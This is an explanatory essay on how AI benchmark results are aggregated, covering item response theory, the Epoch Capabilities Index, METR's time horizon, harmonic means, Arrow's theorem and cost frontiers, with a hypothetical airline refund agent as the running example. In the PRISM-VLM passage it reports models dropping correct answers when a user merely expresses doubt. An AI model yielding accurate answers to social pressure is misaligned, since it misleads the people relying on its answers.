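A weighted average requires someone to set the weights by hand, and it works only if every agent takes the same tests. Suppose an older agent passed 80% of the airline's test of easy refund requests last year, and a new agent has now passed 60% of a much harder test. The raw scores don't show which agent is better, and no choice of weights would help, because the two agents never took the same test.

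Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers, and their standard solution is item response theory. This statistical model estimates test-takers' ability and test difficulty together from the results, so nobody has to decide how much a hard request is worth. Suppose a dozen other agents took both of the airline's sets and averaged 85% on the easy one and 45% on the hard one. The older agent did slightly worse than the average on its set and the new agent did much better than the average on its own, so the new one is probably stronger.

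### Ability and difficulty on one scale

In a common version of the model, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

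An average score does not link the test-taker to the question in this way. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of a model that scores 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark. That figure alone would lead one to expect the model to have the same chance of success on the easiest question as on the hardest. The score describes how one system did on one set of questions, and it is a poor predictor of results on other mathematics benchmarks.

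### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI value. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope.

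Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 is 5.4 points below both. Its expected score on WeirdML is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(0.08 × 5.4)), or 39%. The same calculation gives 24% for ARC-AGI. Epoch AI reports 25%, presumably because it used an unrounded slope.

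| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain 2 × ln 4 ÷ α points, which is about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty well, but it soon becomes too easy for stronger models and too hard for weaker ones. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range.

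The formula can also estimate a model's capability from its score. A model that scored 59% on WeirdML would have an estimated capability of about 150, and so would a model that scored 72% on ARC-AGI, even if neither had taken the other's test. But Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are poor evidence of how far above or below a benchmark the model is.

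### Estimating everything at once

At the start, nobody knows the capabilities, the difficulties or the slopes. Software can estimate them together because many models have taken more than one benchmark. An older snapshot of Epoch AI's data shows how three mathematics tests connect models from different years:

| Model | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (OTIS Mock AIME) | Expert problems (FrontierMath) | ECI |
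|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | – | – | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – | 126 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | – | 87% | 25% | 150 |

Llama 2 and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but GPT-4o mini shares one with each. With enough such links, the software can put all the models on one scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They looked for the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

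The index now uses a Bayesian method, which finds a range of plausible values for every unknown instead of a single best one. It starts by treating a very wide range of capabilities and difficulties as equally likely, then uses the scores to narrow that range. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence. It does not use release dates or computing power. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible values, and Epoch AI publishes it with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

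Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 because the results alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The two reference models have no uncertainty by definition, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. An ECI value is meaningful only when compared with another or converted into expected scores. Because the software fits all the parameters jointly, adding results for other models can slightly change a model's value.

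In October 2026, Artificial Analysis began publishing the Progress Index alongside its existing hand-weighted Intelligence Index. It describes the new index as a scale estimated with item response theory that allows comparisons between models released years apart. Such comparisons are difficult with the hand-weighted index because its tests keep changing. In version 4.3 of that index, the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, Artificial Analysis reported that a model whose developer had promised to release the weights was 12 points behind. The totals alone don't show how much of the change came from new models and how much from new tests.

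The Progress Index involves choices too. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots only each model's highest-scoring effort setting. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. A company that plans to run the model cheaply would learn little from its best score.

### Someone still chooses the benchmarks

An estimated scale also has weights, but they come from the data. In item response theory, the information a result carries about a test-taker's ability is proportional to α²p(1 − p), where α is the slope of the test's curve and p is the chance of success. For a model with an ECI of 145.4, p is 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. If the two are equally noisy, ARC-AGI carries about seven times as much information because its slope is steeper. For a model at 170, the expected score on ARC-AGI is 99%, so it carries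 very little information, and WeirdML carries almost three times as much. The weights therefore adjust as models improve, unlike AgentBench's fixed weights.

But a benchmark that separates models well doesn't necessarily matter to a user. If almost every agent passes the airline's identity check, that test will have little influence on the scale, even though the airline would reject any agent that failed it.

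The choice of benchmarks also determines what "capability" means. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It leaves out those with Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. If it added a dozen coding benchmarks, the scale would reflect coding ability more heavily, and models unusually good at coding would probably rank higher.

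The scores can also be biased, because developers may publish only their models' best results. Epoch AI therefore also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, but it can't fully correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that open-weights developers do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far their models trail the leading ones. Ho and colleagues add that outside sources generally don't test every model with the same harness, so differences between harnesses affect the index.

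Anthropic's internal version of the index illustrates how much the selection matters. It appeared in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety and capability tests. Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with its own results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The two datasets overlap only a little, so values on the Anthropic ECI (AECI) are not comparable with those on the public index.

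Anthropic wanted to detect any acceleration in AI progress, because a sharp one might mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development. It fitted one straight line to the AECI values of its earlier leading models and another to those of its later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models it used to divide the two groups. AECI values can't show what caused such a change. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains to human research, but said it could not publish the details.

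To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the scale 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large, partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, and that another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic still kept the measure, and its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on it.

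### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is also an estimated scale, but its unit is easier to understand. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, recorded how long skilled people took to complete each task and how often an AI agent succeeded at it. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. It does not measure how long the agent itself takes.

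The calculation resembles item response theory, with one important difference. The difficulty of a task comes from the time people needed and not from the results of the models:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β shows how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms mean that each doubling of a task's length counts as the same increase in difficulty.

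A 50% success rate is much too low for an airline. Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7. According to the formula, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about one hour, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take about two and a half minutes. A clerk might need roughly that long for a simple refund, so a horizon of several hours doesn't guarantee that an agent will handle refunds reliably.

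The measure has other limits. Human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an agent, since a person may need a day to read files that an agent can search in a minute. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering and related fields, so a horizon measured on them may not hold for customer service. The horizon is also hard to estimate for an agent that completes nearly all the longest tasks, which is the same problem that strong models pose for a saturated benchmark.

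The horizon and the ECI rank models fairly similarly. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models in METR's data, then tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect prediction). Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long.

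The two scales differ more on how fast AI is improving. The ECI rises steadily, while METR's time horizon curves sharply upward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which uses version 1.1 of METR's measure, takes the logarithm of each horizon so that progress looks roughly like a straight line. Even with this adjustment, Epoch AI finds that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, while progress on the time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year.

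*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, argues that neither curve shows the true shape of progress. If capability were proportional to the horizon itself, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI. Few people would accept that conclusion, but the ECI's straight line also depends on a choice.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. That follows from the formula it chose. Replacing every capability C with exp(C) and changing the formula to compensate would leave the predicted scores exactly the same, but progress that had looked steady would look explosive. The data can show which model is stronger and what scores to expect from it, but showing whether progress is steady or accelerating also requires an assumption about the scale.

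### Is ability one quantity?

The main objection to these scales is that one number cannot describe a model that is strong in some areas and weak in others. The airline's agent A leads on single skills and on the whole task, but B leads when faults occur. In the ECI formula, a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark, as long as the slopes are positive, so no pair of capability values can reproduce the airline's table. Fitting the formula would mean treating either A's two leads or B's lead as noise, even though B's lead may be the most useful result for the airline.

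Ho and colleagues admit that a single number is a simplification but argue that it works, and there is good evidence that it often does. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions had an average R² of 0.81. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median Spearman correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model that does well on one kind of test usually does well on others.

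Some of that agreement probably comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at almost everything, even if the abilities involved are barely related. The airline is comparing two current agents, and a three-year trend is much weaker evidence of how they differ.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after accounting for general capability. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum that explains the most of what is left. The first component explained about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, as one would expect of a general ability.

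The second component was only on the edge of statistical significance, but it followed a clear pattern. Models scored high on it if they did better on agent tasks, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, than their general capability would suggest. TheAgentCompany, the benchmark of office work, had the largest weight. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 had the lowest score, which means it was weaker on agent tasks than its results elsewhere would suggest, not that it was a poor agent.

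This matters to anyone buying an agent, because the general score is worst at describing the skill they want. But the evidence is limited. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from similar results, which could make the data look more orderly than they are. Still, Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern using another method. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images.

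Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. In what it calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each and the scores rise together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

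In a deep world, the airline could choose the model with the highest general score and expect it to handle refunds well. But a model's index score could rise for a year in a contingent world without the model getting any better at handling payment timeouts.

### Scales with several abilities

One response is to use the same method to estimate several numbers. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general one. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, its mathematics scores are those expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

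Another approach infers the abilities from the data. In 2026, researchers extended the ECI to four abilities and added people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Comparing people with models makes the weakness of a single scale obvious. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The four abilities roughly corresponded to abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version.

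Estimating several abilities takes more data than estimating one. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the software produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to specify, for example, that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on the agent scale. A single number is less realistic, but researchers can estimate it more reliably from the available data.

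*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* divides ability much more finely and finds that models have improved steadily on every dimension it could observe. Its questions are all text and include no agent tasks, so it can't show whether models have improved as quickly at working with tools.

### Predicting 112 tests from 16 questions

The best test of an ability scale is whether it predicts results that weren't used to estimate it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a dataset called WILD, which records the answer of every one of 65 models to each of 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The ECI, by contrast, uses only each model's total score on a benchmark.

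Their statistical model combines a general ability with several narrower ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(g + k₁a₁ + k₂a₂ + … − δ)))

The general ability g affects the answers to every question. Each question's values of k set how much the narrower abilities a₁, a₂ and so on affect the answers to it. The fitting method is designed to rely mainly on g when there are few answers.

In each round, they used the full results of 55 models to estimate the properties of the questions, then tested the other ten models as if they were new. The software chose questions for each model one at a time, picking whichever would most improve the software's predictions given the answers so far. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks the model had not yet attempted. The predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and by less than 6 after 128 questions.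 Individual predictions could be much further off.

The researchers could also make testing cheaper. A question about faulty tables costs about 60 times as much to run as one about world religions, because the model processes far more text. When the software took cost into account, it reached the same accuracy with 22,000 tokens (units of text) instead of 141,000.

The results partly support a single scale. When the software chose all the questions in advance, a statistical model with one general ability predicted about as well as one that added narrower abilities, until the test reached 32 questions. The narrower abilities helped more in longer tests and when the software adapted its questions to each language model. General ability seems to be enough for a rough forecast, and adding narrower abilities improves the forecast once there is enough data to measure them.

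The ten models had not attempted these tasks before, but the software already had results on them from 55 other models. To predict an agent's success at refunds, the airline would therefore first have to run many other agents on its refund scenarios. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too. WILD consists largely of exam-style questions and coding problems, which don't show what an agent will do when a payment times out.

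## The case against a single score

Suppose agent A's developers raise its single-skill score from 95 to 100. Its equal-weight composite rises from 68.3 to 70.0, level with B's, although A still fails 60 of every 100 trials that include a fault. When strength on one component makes up for weakness on another, the effect is called compensation. Every weighted sum allows it, and changing the weights only changes how many points on one component make up for a point lost on another.

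Opponents of single scores think that an agent's strengths should not make up for certain weaknesses. A customer who never receives her $240 gains nothing from the agent's skill at formatting payment requests. They also point out that users want different things from an agent, so a ranking that suits one company may mislead another.

### Failures that other scores shouldn't offset

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint instead. They do this because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would do well in any average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, where most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

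Even a separate safety score can hide the worst cases. Rabanser and colleagues calculate theirs like this:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one in 4%. An airline would want serious violations listed separately.

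Many benchmarks score all failures the same. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In one of the paper's transcripts from τ-bench's airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. The researchers discarded the scores from the harness used in that run because its instructions included examples from the benchmark. The transcript therefore shows that an agent can make this kind of mistake, but not how often it happens.

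### Rules that limit compensation

A tester can keep a single number and still make it harder for strengths to offset weaknesses. The table shows five scoring rules applied to the airline's agents, and the last column shows A with a perfect single-skill score.

| Rule | A | B | A with perfect single skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 68.3 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Geometric mean | 64.3 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
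| Harmonic mean | 60.2 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Minimum | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| At least 50 on every layer | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. Equal percentage gains count equally, so raising a score from 40 to 44 helps as much as raising one from 80 to 88. The harmonic mean divides 3 by the sum of 1 ÷ score and penalises low scores more heavily. The minimum and the threshold don't let high scores make up for a low one, so A gains nothing from its perfect single-skill results.

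*PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) uses the harmonic mean to rank 42 small models that interpret images. It scores each model from 0 to 1 on seven abilities, including counting objects and keeping a correct answer when the user questions it. Gemma-3-4B scored 0.011 on keeping correct answers. The arithmetic mean of its seven scores is 0.375, but the harmonic mean is 0.065, the lowest of the 42 models.

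That result also shows that such rules magnify any error in the weakest component. Most of the models that gave up a correct answer did so when the user expressed mild doubt, before the user suggested a false answer. When Park and Kim counted only the cases in which a model adopted the false answer, Gemma's score on this ability rose from 0.01 to 0.88. Its harmonic mean would then be about 0.34. The new figure is an upper bound, because a model that gave up early never saw the false answer, but the harmonic mean still depends heavily on how one test is defined, with a change of up to fivefold.

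All these rules involve value judgements, as weights do. Park and Kim chose the harmonic mean because its results were the hardest to predict from ordinary accuracy. That is a reason to expect the score to provide new information, but it doesn't show how much a weakness harms users. They call the score "a chosen bottleneck-sensitive summary" and treat the seven separate results as the main finding. Three of their models had overall scores between 0.569 and 0.576, but their scores for keeping a correct answer were 0.890, 0.314 and 0.357.

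Using the minimum as the single score assumes that 40% on one test is as bad as 40% on another. For the airline, the test with faults is the hardest, so the minimum will usually be that test's score, whatever the agent scores on the other two layers. An agent that scored 40% on every test would tie with A.

Which agent a threshold eliminates depends on where the tester sets it. Requiring 50% with faults eliminates A, while requiring 70% on the whole task eliminates B. Thresholds also turn small differences in score into a pass or a fail. An agent that recovers from 52% of faults in the long run would fall below a 50% threshold in about three out of ten 100-trial tests.

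### Ranks instead of scores

Another way to combine results is to use only the agents' rank on each measure. This avoids deciding how many Elo points equal one percentage point. If each of the airline's layers counts as one vote, A beats B by two votes to one. But as with min-max rescaling, a small lead counts as much as a large one.

With three or more models, majority votes can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a real example in the results of three models on questions about formal logic:

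| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Short output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and output length. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so there is no overall winner. Three benchmarks that ranked the models the same way would produce the same cycle. The researchers found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

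Averaging each model's ranks always produces an order, but adding other models can change that order. A has ranks of 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33, while B has 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67. Suppose the airline adds agents C and D, which are worse than both on the first two layers but score 50 and 45 with faults. A drops to fourth place on that layer and its average becomes 2, so B now leads even though neither agent's scores have changed.

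When a composite score averages ranks, adding one model can change the order of the others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on history questions by their average rank for accuracy, speed and output length. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously beaten. This happened because Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than one of those two.

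The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no clever rule can remove every problem of this kind. In terms of benchmarks, his theorem says that with at least two tests and three models, no way of combining rankings can satisfy all these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible set of test rankings.
- If every test puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
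- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.
- No single test always decides the result by itself.

Majority voting breaks the first condition, and average ranks break the third. Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use ranks. An average of scores on fixed scales keeps A and B in the same order whichever other agents are tested, but someone has to decide how much a point on each test is worth. Rules that use ranks avoid that decision but break at least one of Arrow's conditions.

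### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured a trade-off between the variety of a benchmark's tests and the stability of its ranking in real benchmarks, including those that average scores. Ten copies of one test would give a very stable ranking but measure only one thing. Tests that rank models differently cover more, but they make the overall ranking depend more on how much weight each test gets.

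They measured diversity on a scale from 0, where every test ranks the models identically, to 1, where the rankings are unrelated. To measure stability in benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in each test with random ones. This should shrink the gaps between the models' scores on a test without changing their order, so the test counts for less in the average. They then used software to search for the combination of changes that would disrupt the overall ranking most.

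SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tests, had a diversity of 0.13, and at most 12% of its model pairs changed order in this search. The more varied OpenLLM had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs changed order. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96. The comparison included artificial benchmarks at both extremes, which probably strengthens the correlation.

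The changes Zhang and Hardt call irrelevant are arguably relevant, because their search could randomise 99% or more of a test's answers, which almost removes the test. When at least half the answers were left intact, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs still changed order. The method also looks for the worst case, so ordinary changes to a benchmark should affect its rankings less.

For benchmarks that use ranks, one study started with the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker ones whose addition would most disturb the order. In more than half of the eleven benchmarks, such additions could move some model by at least half the length of the ranking.

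### When majority voting works

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but real tests don't produce all of them. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns that rule out cycles. If the results follow any one of these patterns, majority voting gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions, although for the first two the number of measures must also be odd.

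Rankings are **single-peaked** when the models can be placed on a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 ranked first on speed, and another version of GPT-4, which fits between them on the line, ranked first on output length. This middle model ranked above each of the other two on two of the three measures.

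Rankings are group-separable if any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each measure ranks every model in one group above every model in the other. Which group ranks higher may differ between measures.

**Near agreement.** Any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The researchers checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures on the 57 subjects. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held for every subject. However, the patterns were most common where combining the measures mattered least. When all the measures were versions of accuracy, differing mainly in how strictly they matched the answer's text, the rankings were single-peaked for every subject in 99% of combinations. The figure was 33% when the measures included speed or output length.

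A consistent ranking can exist even when the results fit none of the patterns. In another collection, OpenML, only 4 of 80 datasets fitted a pattern, but majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40. On another 21, one model beat every other, although the full ranking contained a cycle. Someone who needs only the best model can therefore often find it without a complete ranking.

But a consistent result isn't necessarily fair to every user. A beats B by two layers to one partly because the airline has only one layer with faults. If the airline split that layer into timeouts and missing tools, and B won both, the vote would be tied. So here too, the number of tests of each kind determines how much that kind counts.

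### Letting users set the weights

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue that no ranking of language models can satisfy everyone. They use the economic concept of utility, the benefit a person gets from a product, to compare what users value with what earns a model a place on a leaderboard.

One objection to leaderboards is that they reward only improvements that change a model's rank. Suppose a simple model scores 78%, a better one 81% and a large leading model 92%. Many developers might want a small, fast model that scores 85%, but it would not take first place, so researchers have little reason to build one. Leaderboards also ignore the cost of running a model, and usually give no credit for fairness or for coping with unfamiliar inputs.

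Ethayarajh and Jurafsky would require leaderboards to report practical facts about each model, such as its size, speed and energy use. Users could then remove models that miss their requirements, set their own weights and see a new ranking. Dynascore, a scoring system introduced in 2021, implemented adjustable weights.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* offered a tool that recommends models based on the user's priorities for intelligence, speed and cost. This helps a buyer who cares mostly about price. But if "intelligence" is a single score, those priorities do not let a buyer give handling payment faults more weight than physics.

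People may also struggle to say what weights they want. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking what they would pay for a specific improvement, such as cutting response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. The airline could ask its managers what they would pay to avoid one double refund. Evaluators could also infer preferences from the models people already use, but companies rarely publish that information, and buyers may have chosen badly.

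### Leaving some pairs unordered

A partial ranking places one agent above another only if the first is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It leaves A and B unordered because each beats the other on at least one measure. An agent that scored 80, 60 and 35 would rank below both, so the airline could reject it without choosing any weights.

Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, apply this rule to optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training. They compared three optimizers on eight training problems by the quality and speed of the results. They then measured how typical each of the eight partial rankings was, rather than averaging them. The least typical ranking came from an older type of network trained on *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimizer beat two enhanced versions of itself. An average would have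 hidden that exception. An airline could use the same approach to find refund scenarios in which agents rank in an unusual order.

Partial rankings become less useful as the number of tests grows. If the tests were unrelated and had no ties, the chance that one of two equally good agents would win all n tests would be 2 × 0.5ⁿ, or 25% for three tests and 0.4% for nine. Results on real tests are usually correlated, which makes a clean sweep more likely, but a buyer who uses many tests can still expect a long list of agents that no other agent beats on every test.

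A tester may also be unable to rank agents because there is too little evidence. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) describes software that examines an unfinished comparison and decides whether to report it, run more tasks or decline to name a winner. More testing may settle the ranking when evidence is lacking, but for A and B it may only confirm that each is better at something.

### Success against cost

Cost is an obvious measure to report separately, because a company knows its own budget. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued for controlling for cost in agent evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues did so on a larger scale, running nine models on nine benchmarks and plotting each agent's success rate against the cost of its run.

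The best trade-offs between cost and performance form a line called the Pareto frontier. An agent off the frontier costs more than an alternative that does at least as well. The frontier can also include mixtures of agents, since a company can send some requests to one agent and the rest to another.

Their results on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks include these four agents, all in the same harness:

| Model | Success rate | Cost of the run | On the frontier |
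|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | $42.11 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | $180.49 | No |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 30% | $52.78 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | $2.00 | Yes |

Only two of the 14 configurations, Sonnet and Gemini, were on the frontier of cost and success. A buyer could reject the other 12 without deciding how much a success was worth. Opus, for example, cost more than four times as much as Sonnet and completed one task fewer. On other benchmarks, an average of fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier.

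However, the plot can't correct for a faulty test. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns empty replies passes 38% of these airline tasks. Such an agent costs almost nothing to run, and it would push Gemini off the frontier and beat nine of the 14 configurations on success rate. The models are also old, so the table is now useful as an example of the method but not as buying advice.

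Prices also change quickly. OpenAI's o3 had become 80% cheaper since its release. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the researchers plotted success against the amount of text processed, but in one when they plotted it against dollar cost. Publishing both the amount of text processed and the dollar cost lets a buyer recalculate the cost when prices change.

### Somebody still has to choose

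Supporters of composites reply that separate results are hard to act on. If the airline learns only that A is better at some things and B at others, it still doesn't know which agent to deploy, and without a written rule a manager will weigh the results privately.

This is a strong argument against publishing only a table of separate results. It is weaker against a buyer who uses those results to shorten the list before making any trade-offs. Gordienko and colleagues recommend a similar approach when comparing models by majority vote. If no model beats all the others, they take the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it, then choose from that group according to the application's priorities. On OpenML, this shortened the list for 18 of the 19 datasets with no outright winner.

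The last choice still requires a price, but it may only be the price of a failed task. In the figures above, Sonnet completed 17 more airline tasks than Gemini and cost $40.11 more. If the scores are accurate, Sonnet is cheaper overall when each failure costs the airline more than $2.36 in staff time and compensation. A manager can check that figure against the company's accounts much more easily than they could check a weight of 15%.

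A regulator may only need to decide which agents are safe enough to use, so it can set a limit for each serious risk without ranking the agents that pass. Setting these limits still takes judgement, since a stricter limit on how often an agent issues the same refund twice may keep a useful agent off the market. But the regulator can defend each limit by the harm it is meant to prevent.

The airline could do both. If it requires an agent to recover from at least half of all faults, A fails and the airline chooses B. If it requires only 40%, both agents pass, and the airline has to weigh B's better recovery against A's lead on ordinary refunds.

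## Do skill scores predict success on whole tasks?

If skill scores predicted success on whole tasks, the airline could skip most of its expensive scenarios. It could test the booking lookup, the fare decision and the payment request separately, then calculate how often customers would get the right refund. A low score is informative either way, because an agent that can't do a necessary step can't do the whole task. The dispute is over how well a high score predicts success on the whole task.

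### Multiplying the steps

The simplest prediction multiplies the success rates of the steps. Suppose an agent finds the right booking 95% of the time, works out the right refund 90% of the time and sends a valid payment request 95% of the time. Its predicted success rate is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81

or 81%. Longer tasks fare much worse. Ten steps at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

This calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent. In practice, a confusing request may cause failures at several steps, concentrating them in fewer trials. The agent would complete 90% of its refunds if every failed lookup and payment request happened in a trial where the fare decision also failed, and 80% if no two failures happened in the same trial. Dependence between failures can therefore raise or lower the completion rate, but for these three steps the rate must stay between 80%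 and 90%.

The calculation also treats every mistake as final. An agent that opens the wrong booking may detect that the name doesn't match and search again. If it repairs half its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 60% to 78%.

Testers often know only an agent's average score per step. If they predict its success on whole tasks by raising that average to the power of the number of steps, they assume that the steps are equally hard, and the prediction is too high when they aren't. For example, an agent that always succeeds at nine steps and succeeds half the time at the other one averages 95%. The predicted success rate is about 60%, but the agent completes 50% of its tasks.

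The most important assumption is that each step is as hard inside the whole task as it was in its own test. In the whole task, the agent works from information it retrieved itself, perhaps after a long conversation, and it has to realise that the fare decision comes next. If that makes the step harder, the prediction will be too high.

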